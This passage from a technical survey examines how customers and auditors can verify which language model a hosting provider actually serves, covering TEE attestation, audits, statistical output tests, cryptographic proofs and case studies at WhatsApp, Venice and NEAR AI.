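| Tinfoil | No usable evidence collected | Stage 1 | Inputs that the operator controls cannot affect the path of the prompt |
| Phala's own models | Gaps for every model | Stage 0 | The operator can log in to the machine |
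| Venice | Fully green for one model, GLM-5 | Stage 0 to 1 for the machines, Stage 0 for its instructions to AI agents | Dependence on other hosts; instructions that omit the standard checks |

The automated results differ from the verdicts in both directions. Tinfoil reached Stage 1 because a reviewer had read its configuration, even though the probe collected nothing usable. Venice had the only fully green row in the automated results, but an AI agent following Venice's published instructions would have skipped verification and trusted the first key it received.

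Phala's case shows why better automation would not be enough. Its machines booted a developer edition of the operating system, and a startup script copied a login key supplied by the operator into the administrator's account. The measurement covered this script, so the attestation accurately identified software that lets the operator log in as administrator. A program can confirm that a signature is valid and that a hash matches the expected one, but someone first has to read the script and realise what it permits. The automated tests also don't cover governance, the origin of encryption keys or reproducible builds.

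Stage 1 mainly limits the operator and protects less well against strangers. In November 2026, six months after NEAR AI received its verdict, an attacker exploited flaws in its attested software and ran malicious code.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* has graded blockchain networks on a similar scale since 2023, from control by a few entities at Stage 0 to control by code at Stage 2. *ERC-TBA*, a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a similar scale, with Stages 0 to 3, for services that use TEEs.

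Academic and industry schemes use other criteria. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* ranks services by who reviews them. At the lowest level, the provider's own staff sign and log a statement about each release. The middle level adds reproducible builds and outside reviewers with private access, and the top level opens the source to everyone. In a study of more than 800 non-experts, people were more comfortable sharing personal data at the higher levels. The study measured their confidence, which could rise whether or not the reviewers found anything. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg rank commercial clouds by how much of the hardware and software customers can attest. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, ranks deployments by how deeply they integrate the technology, so a host could rank highly even if no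 outsider had read its code.

### Checking the auditors

Servan-Schreiber and Berra object that an auditor is one more party to trust, and often one paid by the provider. The objection is strongest against commissioned reviews such as EY's, because readers of the report cannot repeat the tests.

When the evidence is public, anyone with the skill can repeat an audit by downloading the same version of the source and trying again. A report that follows Miller's guide gives that exact version, the promise as the auditor understood it, every attempt to break that promise and the result, and whatever the auditor left out. The auditor signs the report, so if the auditor has approved an obvious backdoor, the signature shows who approved it. Signatures expose log operators in the same way, because two signed receipts that contradict each other prove that someone altered the history.

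The auditor also stays out of the connection. The client still checks the hardware's signature and the measurement, so an auditor who lies about a release can't pass off different software as that release. Customers must trust the auditor's judgement that the code is sound, but otherwise they would have to trust the provider's.

Being able to repeat an audit is most useful against a dishonest or careless auditor. It helps less when competent people overlook the same thing. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption, including his own, covered the same code and missed the same flaw.

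## The view that the outputs or the computation should be checked directly

Four reviewers could miss the same flaw at Venice because code reviewers have to guess where to look. A third approach doesn't require reviewing the code. To check which model answered, an auditor can test the answers or have the host prove what computation produced them.

An answer comes at the end of the model-identity chain, so testing it covers every link at once, including gateways that nobody measured and settings that nobody thought to check. The test can also catch a host that loads the right weights but runs them badly. It doesn't need a chip maker's signature, an advantage that attacks on the hardware have made more valuable. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IMMACULATE* that moving large services onto GPUs with a protected mode would require an expensive redesign, particularly for companies that run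 models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs.

### Model equality testing

A customer can run the simplest kind of check without telling the host. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the customer collects one sample of answers from the host and another from the published weights, using the same prompts and settings, then tests whether a single model could plausibly have produced both.

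Models choose their tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) partly at random, so the auditor compares how similar the answers are within each pile and across the two. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt it is

MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*)

where *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference weights, *q* and *q*′ are two from the host, and *k* counts the positions at which a pair of answers has the same token. Suppose that pairs from the same pile match at 6 of 50 positions on average. If the host runs the right model, mixed pairs should also match at about 6, and the statistic is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 4 positions, it is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. The auditor averages this over all the prompts.

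Chance alone will push the statistic a little away from zero. To find out how far, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recompute the statistic after each shuffle. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the original, the auditor rejects the idea that the piles came from the same model.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five Llama and Mistral models, asking them to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts. They compared each model with versions rounded to lower precision and with a version that put a hidden watermark in its text. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference that few customers would mind. It was nearly perfect at telling entirely different models apart, except that it separated Llama-3.1 8B from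 Llama-3.1 70B just 75% of the time when the auditor had only plain text to compare, as is usual with a commercial host. A host trying to save money would choose exactly this swap, since the smaller model costs far less to run and writes in a similar style.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers turned the test on 31 endpoints at nine hosts, all offering Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and still flagged 11 endpoints. No single test cost them more than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not get the results before publication.)

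A flag does not show why the outputs differ. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, yet Perplexity's answers read like Llama's with less variety. The right weights with different sampling settings could produce that pattern. Customers may well object to not getting the behaviour they expected, but this would not be model substitution.

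### Which substitutions escape

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a host could evade such tests. The easiest is to keep the model but round its weights more coarsely. They trained text classifiers to tell the original models from 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Exam-style benchmarks did little better. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, because a model can't reliably report how its weights were rounded, and a host can instruct it to give a false name.

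Model equality testing also performed poorly on the smaller models, where its power against 8-bit rounding stayed below 20%. Gao and colleagues found a power of 77.4%, but that is a median over several models and kinds of change, so the power for any one of them could be much lower. On larger models, the test worked until the host mixed its answers. When only one answer in five came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the host no more often than it would flag an honest one.

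Mixing works so well because the MMD is a squared distance. If the host substitutes a share *f* of its answers, the statistic shrinks to *f*² of its value under full substitution. If it substitutes one answer in five, the statistic falls to 4% of that value. The auditor then needs roughly 1/*f*² times as many answers, or 25 times as many, to have the same statistical power.

That would still cost less than $25 at Gao and colleagues' prices. The main obstacle is that a larger sample also makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences. GPUs round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits and occasionally lead the model to choose a different token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with the randomness switched off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They also note that reputable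 hosts can differ measurably from the reference weights just because they use different serving software. An auditor who collects thousands of answers will probably find some difference at almost every host, and then has to decide how large a difference to accept.

More information from the host would help. Some hosts return log probabilities, which show how likely each chosen token was under the model. Cai and colleagues call these the strongest signal that software alone can offer, sensitive enough to reveal rounding or a minor version change, although they vary a little between GPUs. In March 2025, however, four of the 11 providers they surveyed returned none, and a host that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop returning them. In the best-known critique of output tests, the researchers concluded that TEEs, which rely on attestation, offer the most robust protection against substitution.

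Later work has tried to extract more information from the text. In the rank-based uniformity test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor collects one answer per prompt from the host and typically 100 from the reference model. The auditor then ranks the host's answer among the reference answers by how likely its tokens are under the reference model. Across many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the host is running the reference model and cluster if it is running a substitute. Because the host receives each prompt only once, the auditor can vary the prompts and look more like an ordinary customer.

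Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, check which model a host is running by planting a signal in the short reasoning summary that many services now show beside the answer. For each model, the auditor secretly chooses a set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use them slightly more often. The auditor then counts those words in a published summary and compares the count with what the claimed model normally produces. In the researchers' tests, this reliably exposed swaps between model families and sizes. But the host has to run the add-on, and a host that generates the summary and the answer separately could have the claimed model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

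### How many requests to check

Model equality testing evaluates a batch of answers as a whole. Mixing protects the host much less if a check can evaluate a single request.

Suppose the host substitutes a share *f* of requests, and a check on a substituted request catches it with probability *d*. A check on a randomly chosen request then succeeds with probability *fd* and fails with probability 1 − *fd*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the host at least once is

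1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

If a host substitutes one request in 100, a perfect check (*d* = 1) needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of detecting at least one substitution, and a check that detects half of substitutions needs about 600. The table gives the number of runs for other cases. Its last column uses 1.3%, the lowest detection rate in Guo and colleagues' main results.

| Share substituted | *d* = 100% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 1.3% |
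|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 230,000 |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/(*fd*) checks. This number does not depend on how many requests the host handles, so a few thousand checks can cover a service with a billion requests a day. This makes it practical to use a check that is far too slow to run on every request.

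### IMMACULATE's random audits

IMMACULATE builds on this arithmetic. The host proves only the requests that an auditor selects, and has to fix its evidence before it learns which ones those are. Guo and colleagues also had to deal with rounding. Two honest runs can pick different tokens at some point, after which the texts drift apart and nobody can usefully compare them. The procedure goes as follows:

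1. The host publishes a hash of the claimed model at full precision. It need not publish the weights.
2. For each request, the host runs its usual faster version and logs the scores from which the model picks every token. It returns a hash of this log with the answer. Even for the largest open models, the log takes only about 1 KB per token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Only after receiving the answer and the hash does the auditor ask for a proof.
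4. The host runs the request again on the full-precision model and forces it to pick the same tokens as before. The two runs therefore stay in step, and their scores can be compared token by token.
5. The host proves that it used the model behind the published hash, that the logged scores lead to the tokens it returned and billed, and that the distances between the two sets of scores are as it reports.
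6. The auditor counts the tokens at which the distance exceeds a set limit, and flags the request if there are too many of them.

The distance ranges from 0, when two sets of scores give every token the same probability, to 1. When Llama-3 70B ran at 16 bits, as claimed, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. This share rose to 1.7% when the model ran at 8 bits and to 11% when Llama-3 8B replaced it.

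On single requests the evidence is thinner. In their main results, which cover several models and tasks, Guo and colleagues flagged between 42% and 99% of requests that went to a smaller model, but only between 1.3% and 10.3% of those that went to an 8-bit copy. They had set the limits strictly to keep false alarms below one in 100,000. (This rate is an extrapolation from the shape of the data, since none of the few thousand honest requests they ran set off an alarm.)

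Even at that rate, an auditor who makes 23,000 checks has about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm about an honest host. Guo and colleagues therefore propose around 3,000 audits a day and tolerate up to three flags a day. On cautious assumptions, a host that cheats on a tenth of its requests has at least a 30% chance of exceeding that limit on any day, and about a two in 100,000 chance of staying within it for a month. They assume that a dishonest host cheats on at least a tenth of requests, because cheating on fewer would hardly be profitable. Catching a host that cheated on only 1% would take ten times as many audits.

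Logging slows the service by 1% or less, but a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At that rate, 3,000 proofs a day take as much machine time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. This would add less than 0.3% to the machine time of a company that handles a billion requests a day, but would more than double it for one that handles a million. Many hosts of open-weight models are closer to the smaller size.

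Guo and colleagues ran the prototype's proving step inside an Intel TEE, so the auditor still relies on Intel's hardware, although only for the audited requests and without needing a protected GPU. A purely mathematical proof could replace the TEE, but it would take much more computation.

### When the host recognises the auditor

In the sampling formula, *f* is the share of substitutions among the requests that the auditor checks. It equals the share among all users' requests only if the host cannot distinguish audit requests from the rest. If the host recognises every audit request, it can answer those with the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. The auditor's *f* is then zero, and the auditor will detect no substitutions however many requests it checks. If the host recognises nine audit requests in ten, the auditor needs ten times as many.

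Cai and colleagues describe how a host might recognize tests by comparing incoming prompts with public benchmark questions and watching for repeated prompts. Model equality testing is easy to spot because it sends the same 25 prompts about ten times each. A new account that asks for proofs every afternoon would also be easy to spot.

The formula also holds only if the auditor's requests are a fair sample of the traffic. A host that substitutes only at busy hours will pass a test run at a quiet hour, and one that substitutes only for a single customer will pass any test run from another account.

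The obvious remedy is to audit requests that real customers have already made, because the host cannot tell when it answers a request whether that request will be audited. IMMACULATE allows this in principle, since every answer comes with a hash and a user can ask for an audit until the host deletes the log. However, somebody has to persuade customers to take part, and whoever checks the proof needs to know the prompt and the reply, which customers who want confidentiality may be unwilling to share.

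### Evidence for every answer

If evidence took little enough computation and storage, the host could attach it to every answer and any customer could check any of them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such evidence, a fingerprint of the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. After every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing the layer's output for all 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding errors mostly affect the small ones.

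To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through the model in one pass and compares the largest numbers with the fingerprint. This is much quicker than generating the text token by token. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and software never produced more than 28 exponent mismatches. The subtlest prompt change tested, a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and a different model produced nearly 128.

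TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues acknowledge gaps. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small, so TOPLOC may distinguish them reliably only when the host and the verifier use the same equipment. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. The most serious gap is that a host can let a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text once to produce a genuine fingerprint. To close this gap, the verifier has to check how the host picked each token. IMMACULATE's proof includes that step. *DiFR* discusses checks in which the host and the verifier share the random seed used to pick tokens, which removes most of the host's freedom to attribute an odd choice to chance.

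A TOPLOC verifier needs the weights and a machine that can run them. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, want customers to manage with neither. In their protocol the customer holds only a short commitment to the weights. The host puts all the activations from a run into a hash tree and sends the customer the root. The customer then picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and the host has to reveal the numbers along it. At each step the customer checks that

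*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

that is, that neuron *j*'s activation really is the weighted sum of the activations feeding into it, passed through the model's fixed function φ. If another model produced the activations, the sums shouldn't come out right with the promised weights.

In tests, the method distinguished Llama-2 7B's chat version from its base model. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would pass, and failed on all of some 3.5 million paths. But they don't claim full security. If a cheat alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path misses the change with probability 4,095/4,096. By the sampling formula, catching it with 95% confidence would take about 12,300 paths, and sending just one takes 3.4 MB. The protocol also reveals some of the weights, so in its present form it can't be used for private models. The researchers leave its security for models with coarsely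 rounded weights to future work.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. It proves mathematically that the host carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the computation, so the weights can stay secret. It also covers every step, which rules out tricks with single neurons. For years, these proofs were too slow to be practical. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days.

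*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) has since improved on that. It proves whole answers at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when spread over several machines. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 2,000-token answer takes about 23 minutes. The table compares these figures, though the models and machines differ.

| Method | Model | Host's extra work | Time to check |
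|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Llama-2 13B | 0.26 ms per token | 81 ms, with the weights |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 5.8 ms to commit to a run | 12 ms per proof |
| zkLLM, as Anchuri and colleagues re-ran it | Llama-2 7B | 388 seconds per run | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.7 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

GPT-2 and Gemma 3 are much smaller than the largest hosted models, such as Kimi K2. A customer in a chat window won't wait 23 minutes for a proof, but an auditor who wants a few hundred a week could, and zero-knowledge proofs of smaller models are now practical for auditing. Unlike IMMACULATE's prototype, these proofs don't require the auditor to trust Intel.

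### Whose consent the check needs

Most of these methods need the host's cooperation, just as attestation does. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models, 50 of which propose defences. Customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against the provider by themselves. Among the defences meant to show that the host serves and bills for the right model, model equality testing was the only one that customers could run by themselves. A host that declines to publish attestations can therefore also decline to log scores or produce proofs, which leaves its customers with the kind of test that is easiest to evade.

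Output checks also require reference answers. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can produce them, and one auditor could publish a set for everyone to use. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show which model was originally served. Zhou and colleagues add that neither comparison can verify the bill, since a host can charge for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated without leaving a trace in the text. IMMACULATE is meant to catch this because its proof covers the token count, but Guo and colleagues offer only a mathematical argument for this and did not test it.

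Confidentiality is a bigger omission. A host can copy every prompt to an advertiser and still return genuine answers, so neither testing the answers nor proving that the host did the arithmetic correctly will reveal the leak. A customer who cares about privacy still needs a TEE, perhaps with separate proofs that the serving software cannot leak data, or some way of hiding the prompt from the host.

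Two recent designs take the last route and check the model with little extra computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods in which the host computes on a prompt it cannot read. The customer hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a list prepared in advance. Because the host can't tell which tokens are the test, it has to run the right model on all of them, or nearly all. Skipping one token at random would usually go unnoticed but would save little work. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while a single step of fine-tuning moved the scores by at least 471. On one pass through Llama-2 7B, the method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system it was compared with, although the encryption still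 makes it far slower than ordinary inference.

In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) remove most of that overhead by splitting the work between two servers. Neither server learns anything about the prompt, and the client can verify the result using information that the model's developer publishes with the weights. The servers do no more work than the model itself requires. A client can use Llama-2 70B this way with 179 MB of local storage, compared with the 140 GB needed to run the model locally. The scheme allows both servers to be malicious, but a customer has to find two operators who will each run the model and can be trusted not to collude.

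## Does the attested fingerprint cover everything that decides which model answers?

Most services that offer evidence about their models rely on attestation, and the three views differ on how much of the service the measurement covers. If a host can change which model answers through something outside the measurement, the client's check still passes after the change. Anyone who relies on that check alone has to show that the measurement leaves out nothing important. Supporters of audits and output tests expect that it usually leaves out something important.

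A machine measures what it loads at startup, but its software then reads settings, a description of the hardware, the model's weights and often the addresses of other machines that will do part of the work. Any of these can change the answers. The measurement covers them only if the provider includes a hash of each one, as Tinfoil does for the weights with Modelwrap, or writes measured code that checks them some other way.

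### What Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp

The most detailed public evidence comes from a review of WhatsApp's Private Processing service, which runs a model inside TEEs so that it can, for instance, summarise a user's messages without Meta being able to read them. Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the service before launch and received a draft report on 4 March 2025, about five weeks after the kickoff call. Of the 28 findings, Trail of Bits rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly. It chose to leave the other eight open, all of them low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons in an appendix to the report.

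Four kinds of flaw among the 28 affected evidence that a promise about the model would also depend on. Many of the 28 have little to do with the measurement. The first six on the list mostly concern ways to identify or single out users, for example by rotating encryption keys. Model identity wasn't the subject, since WhatsApp's users don't pick a model by name.

One was that the machine loaded some of its settings after it had taken its measurement. These were environment variables, short pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD can name a library of code for the program to load before its other libraries. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to run their own code inside the TEE, and the attestation would still have passed. In Trail of Bits' example, the added code sends every message to a secret server, but it could also have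 sent them to a different model. Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols such as dots and dashes in these variables, and the software checks for dangerous ones like LD_PRELOAD.

This remedy suits WhatsApp's promise better than it would suit a promise of model identity. Trail of Bits advises developers either to measure every piece of data that a TEE loads or to treat it as potentially hostile, and Meta chose to treat its variables as potentially hostile. A filter can block a file path that leads to malicious code. But if a host chooses its model through such a variable, a filter wouldn't catch a switch from "Qwen3-32B" to "Qwen3-0.6B", because both names look harmless and contain only letters, digits, dots and dashes. A host that wants to prove which model it runs has to measure the choice itself or, better, the hash of the weights.

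The machine also accepted hardware tables that the measurement left out. These ACPI tables list the devices present and how the operating system should use them. A malicious hypervisor, the host's software for running virtual machines, could have listed invented devices that read and write any part of the memory. The protected machine would have given those devices access to users' messages or encryption keys, again with a valid attestation. Write access also threatens model identity, because an attacker could use it to alter the model server after it has passed every check. Meta fixed this with a custom bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) that verifies signatures on the tables. Any tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

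AMD regularly releases security patches for its TEE firmware, and researchers have published ways to extract encryption keys from older versions. WhatsApp's system checked the patch level, but took it from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could falsify it. The client now reads the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs for the chip, and rejects any level below a minimum written into WhatsApp's code.

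The attestation also contained no timestamp and no random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and connection keys, set up a fake server and shown the same report to new clients indefinitely. Meta now includes in each report the random number that the client sends when opening a connection. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), later research found that relay attacks still affect Meta's service.

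Meta commissioned a separate review of the same service from NCC Group, whose *Public Report* (2025) mentions that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps transparency logs of the TEE images and of hashes of the model's prompts. These prompts are presumably the standing instructions that Meta gives the model. Such instructions can change an answer considerably without any change to the weights. Model hosts could copy this safeguard, which would let outsiders see when a host changed its instructions.

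According to Trail of Bits, negative testing could have caught many of the flaws. In negative testing, developers feed a system malicious inputs or make its components misbehave to see whether the system refuses. Ordinary tests check that a correct machine passes, so they wouldn't have revealed that an incorrect one passed too.

### Nine kinds of failure in six systems

Trail of Bits expected other TEE services to repeat these mistakes. Daniel Kang and his group have since audited six TEE-based AI inference systems in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) gives three examples: verification could pass even though the model did not match, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference. These examples concern the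 computation itself, which the WhatsApp audit touched only indirectly. Six systems are too few to show how common such failures are among hosts in general.

Verification can easily miss a model mismatch, because a measured model server such as vLLM can run hundreds of models. Unless the client also checks a fingerprint of the weights, it has confirmed only that approved software is running some model.

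Generation settings are easier to overlook because changing them leaves the weights intact. The best known is temperature, which controls how adventurous the model is in choosing its next token. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the probability of choosing that token at temperature *T* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens it could choose. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. A host that lowers the temperature without saying so still runs the advertised model, but its answers become less varied, which may be what Gao and colleagues' test picked up at Perplexity. A customer who asked for a particular temperature and didn't get it has a clear complaint, while one who asked only for "Llama-3 8B" has a weaker one.

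A subtler problem is the missing link between CPU and GPU. A client can verify the signatures on genuine reports from both chips without detecting that they are in different machines. Sending both chips the same nonce doesn't prove they are in the same machine, because a host could forward it to a protected GPU that isn't handling the request. The nonce then shows only that both chips signed recently. One remedy is for measured software on the CPU to test the GPU it uses, as Tinfoil's machines do when they start. But this gives the client evidence only about startup, so the client still has to rely on the measured software to send each later request to that GPU.

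Sometimes evidence about the GPU is missing. Phala's gateway passes requests for some models to another host, Chutes. When *Is private inference real yet?* tested two of these models in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, the evidence included neither a GPU attestation nor a hash of the machine's configuration. The registry gave Chutes a Stage 0 verdict because outsiders had too little to examine.

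### Weights outside the measured claims at Venice

Bednar's August 2026 audit of Venice found the same kind of gap, but for the weights. In Venice's encrypted tier, a program on the customer's computer encrypts the prompt, and Venice's network handles only the encrypted text. A gateway in a TEE that Phala operates decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. The gateway checks the router's attestation and ties the connection to the key in that attestation. In a few days of testing, Bednar verified the chain as far as the second machine.

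However, the measured claims include neither the software that serves the model nor the model's weights. A host could load a smaller model, or a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, without changing any value the client compares. Bednar reports no sign that anyone did this, but the attestation couldn't have revealed it.

The gateway assembles its code from a cache at each start and runs a development version of dstack, the open-source framework for TEE software. It records whether the next machine passed verification, but on Venice's route it doesn't block requests if that machine did not pass. A customer's client can therefore apply strict checks and still send the prompt to a gateway that is less strict. The measured settings also allow public logs and detailed error logs, which could expose fragments of failed requests.

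An operator may also be able to log in to the gateway as administrator. Bednar found that the attestation doesn't reveal whether someone supplied a login key when the machine started. This may work the same way as on Phala's own models, where the registry found that a measured script installs a key the operator supplies at startup. WhatsApp had much the same weakness, in which measured code acted on an unmeasured setting.

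Bednar still prefers this arrangement to an ordinary promise not to keep logs. A customer can confirm that the gateway is a genuine Intel TEE and that the encryption key was created inside it. This helps with concerns about confidentiality, but much less with checking whether the advertised model wrote the answer.

### A request for DeepSeek that went to Qwen

On 5 May 2026, NEAR AI answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a considerably smaller model. A weakness in the gateway allowed the substitution, which the client, hermes-agent, detected.

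NEAR AI had been tightening this gateway's security in the weeks before. The gateway had previously found its model machines through a web address that the operator could rewrite. In March and April, NEAR AI removed that address and made the gateway verify each machine's CPU and GPU evidence before using it. But according to the registry, NEAR AI had left the gateway's list of permitted configurations empty, so any Intel TEE with up-to-date patches would pass. The gateway could therefore reject unprotected machines, but it could not distinguish the DeepSeek machine from the Qwen machine.

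The client was stricter. For each model, hermes-agent stores the application's identity, the approved hashes of its configuration, the operating system's hash and the public key of the server that issues keys to the TEEs. It traces the configuration to the specific file for that model, with a fixed version and hash. It also requires the reported model name to match the requested one, and this last rule exposed the switch.

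A name check works only if the service reports the name truthfully. Here it evidently did, which fits an accident or a planned fallback better than a careful fraud, since a deceptive host would have returned the name the customer asked for. An alias could also explain the mismatch innocently. When the registry requested an older version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, NEAR AI returned an error that this was not "a valid model name or alias". The service therefore recognised aliases, and someone may have pointed a retired name at a newer model. But a cheaper model would also have saved the company money, and the available evidence doesn't settle what anyone intended. Whatever the cause, a customer who didn't check the name would have paid for one model and received another.

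The public test results had already suggested a problem with the same link. Four NEAR AI models returned evidence to the registry, and all four passed every check except the one on the machine behind the gateway. Venice's GLM-5, the only model with a fully green result, failed that check too. The registry still marked it green, apparently because it didn't require the check for Venice's type of service.

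### How far stricter clients can go

Defenders of the client's check can say that all these flaws are repairable, and much of the evidence supports them. Trail of Bits describes its findings at WhatsApp as gaps in implementation and deployment, and sees no fundamental flaw in TEEs. Meta at least partly fixed the serious ones before launch. NEAR AI's gateway improved over the spring, and ordinary client software caught its wrong answer. Phala could close the login route on its own models by switching to the production edition of the same operating system, without otherwise changing their configuration, but according to the registry, it hadn't yet done so in May.

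A client can apply rules only to the evidence it receives. The table shows which links of the model-identity chain each finding affects and whether a stricter client alone could have dealt with it.

| Finding | Link in the chain | Could a stricter client catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: settings loaded after the measurement | 4, measured software | No. Someone has to read the code or the machine's image |
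| WhatsApp: unmeasured hardware tables | 4, and 6 if the attacker takes the connection key | No, for the same reason |
| WhatsApp: self-reported patch level | 5, hardware signature | Yes, by reading AMD's certificate |
| WhatsApp: no freshness | 6, connection key | It could refuse, but the server has to add the client's random value |
| Six systems: model mismatch | 1 to 4, from the name to the enforced weights | Yes, if the evidence includes a fingerprint of the weights |
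| Six systems: unchecked generation settings | 4 if fixed at startup, otherwise 8, the answer | Only if the evidence reports the settings |
| Six systems: CPU and GPU not tied to the same inference | 5 and 8 | It could refuse, but could not supply the missing evidence |
| Venice: weights and serving software unmeasured | 3 and 4 | It could refuse, but could not identify the model |
| Venice: code assembled at startup, failed checks tolerated | 7, gateway | Only after a reviewer has found the problem and written a rule |
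| Venice: possible administrator key | 7 | It could refuse the development system, but not find out whether a key exists |
| NEAR AI: Qwen in place of DeepSeek | 1 and 7 | Yes, and one did |

Tampering with WhatsApp's unmeasured settings or hardware tables left the attestation looking valid, so finding these gaps required access that no client has. Meta let its consultants inspect the system before launch, but other outsiders still can't easily do so. According to Trail of Bits, Meta has made progress towards reproducible machine images, but full reproducibility remains hard to achieve.

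Bednar's work required patience and skill but, as far as he describes it, no special permission from Venice. Once such a finding is public, client developers can turn it into a rule, such as rejecting every machine that runs a development system. But a client with that rule would have to refuse Venice's gateway, leaving customers safer but without service until the operator changed the gateway. A developer under pressure to keep the product working may well be tempted to replace the rule with a warning.

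Even a skilled outsider cannot determine whether anyone put a login key into Venice's gateway or why NEAR AI's service answered with Qwen. An investigator would need the operators' records or access to the machines involved to find out. Auditors with private access could ask for these, if the operator had kept them.

Clients can also make mistakes in checking, as WhatsApp's did with patch levels. The registry reports that Phala's verification tool reads the signed tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures, so a forged token would get past that step. The registry's own tests have inherited this flaw. Stricter rules don't help much if the client skips a signature check, and most customers can't tell when it does.

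Testing the answers would cover some of these gaps without anyone having to find them first. Model equality testing should easily detect Qwen served in place of DeepSeek, if the switch lasts long enough for an auditor to collect a sample. But it is weaker at detecting a copy of the right weights at slightly lower precision, a change that Venice's attestation would miss. A host could therefore make that substitution with a fair chance of passing both checks, so measuring the weights is the more reliable remedy.

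Kang's group wants to use mathematical proof in place of some of the search for gaps. Kang accepts that manual audits can find such bugs but thinks it is hard for them to cover every way a program might run. The group's prototype, Verity, comes with proofs that, under stated assumptions, a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model. Attestation then only has to show that the machine runs the software the proofs cover. So far Verity does this for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, compared with 122 billion for the Qwen model that answered in DeepSeek's place.

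## Does genuine attested software keep its promises?

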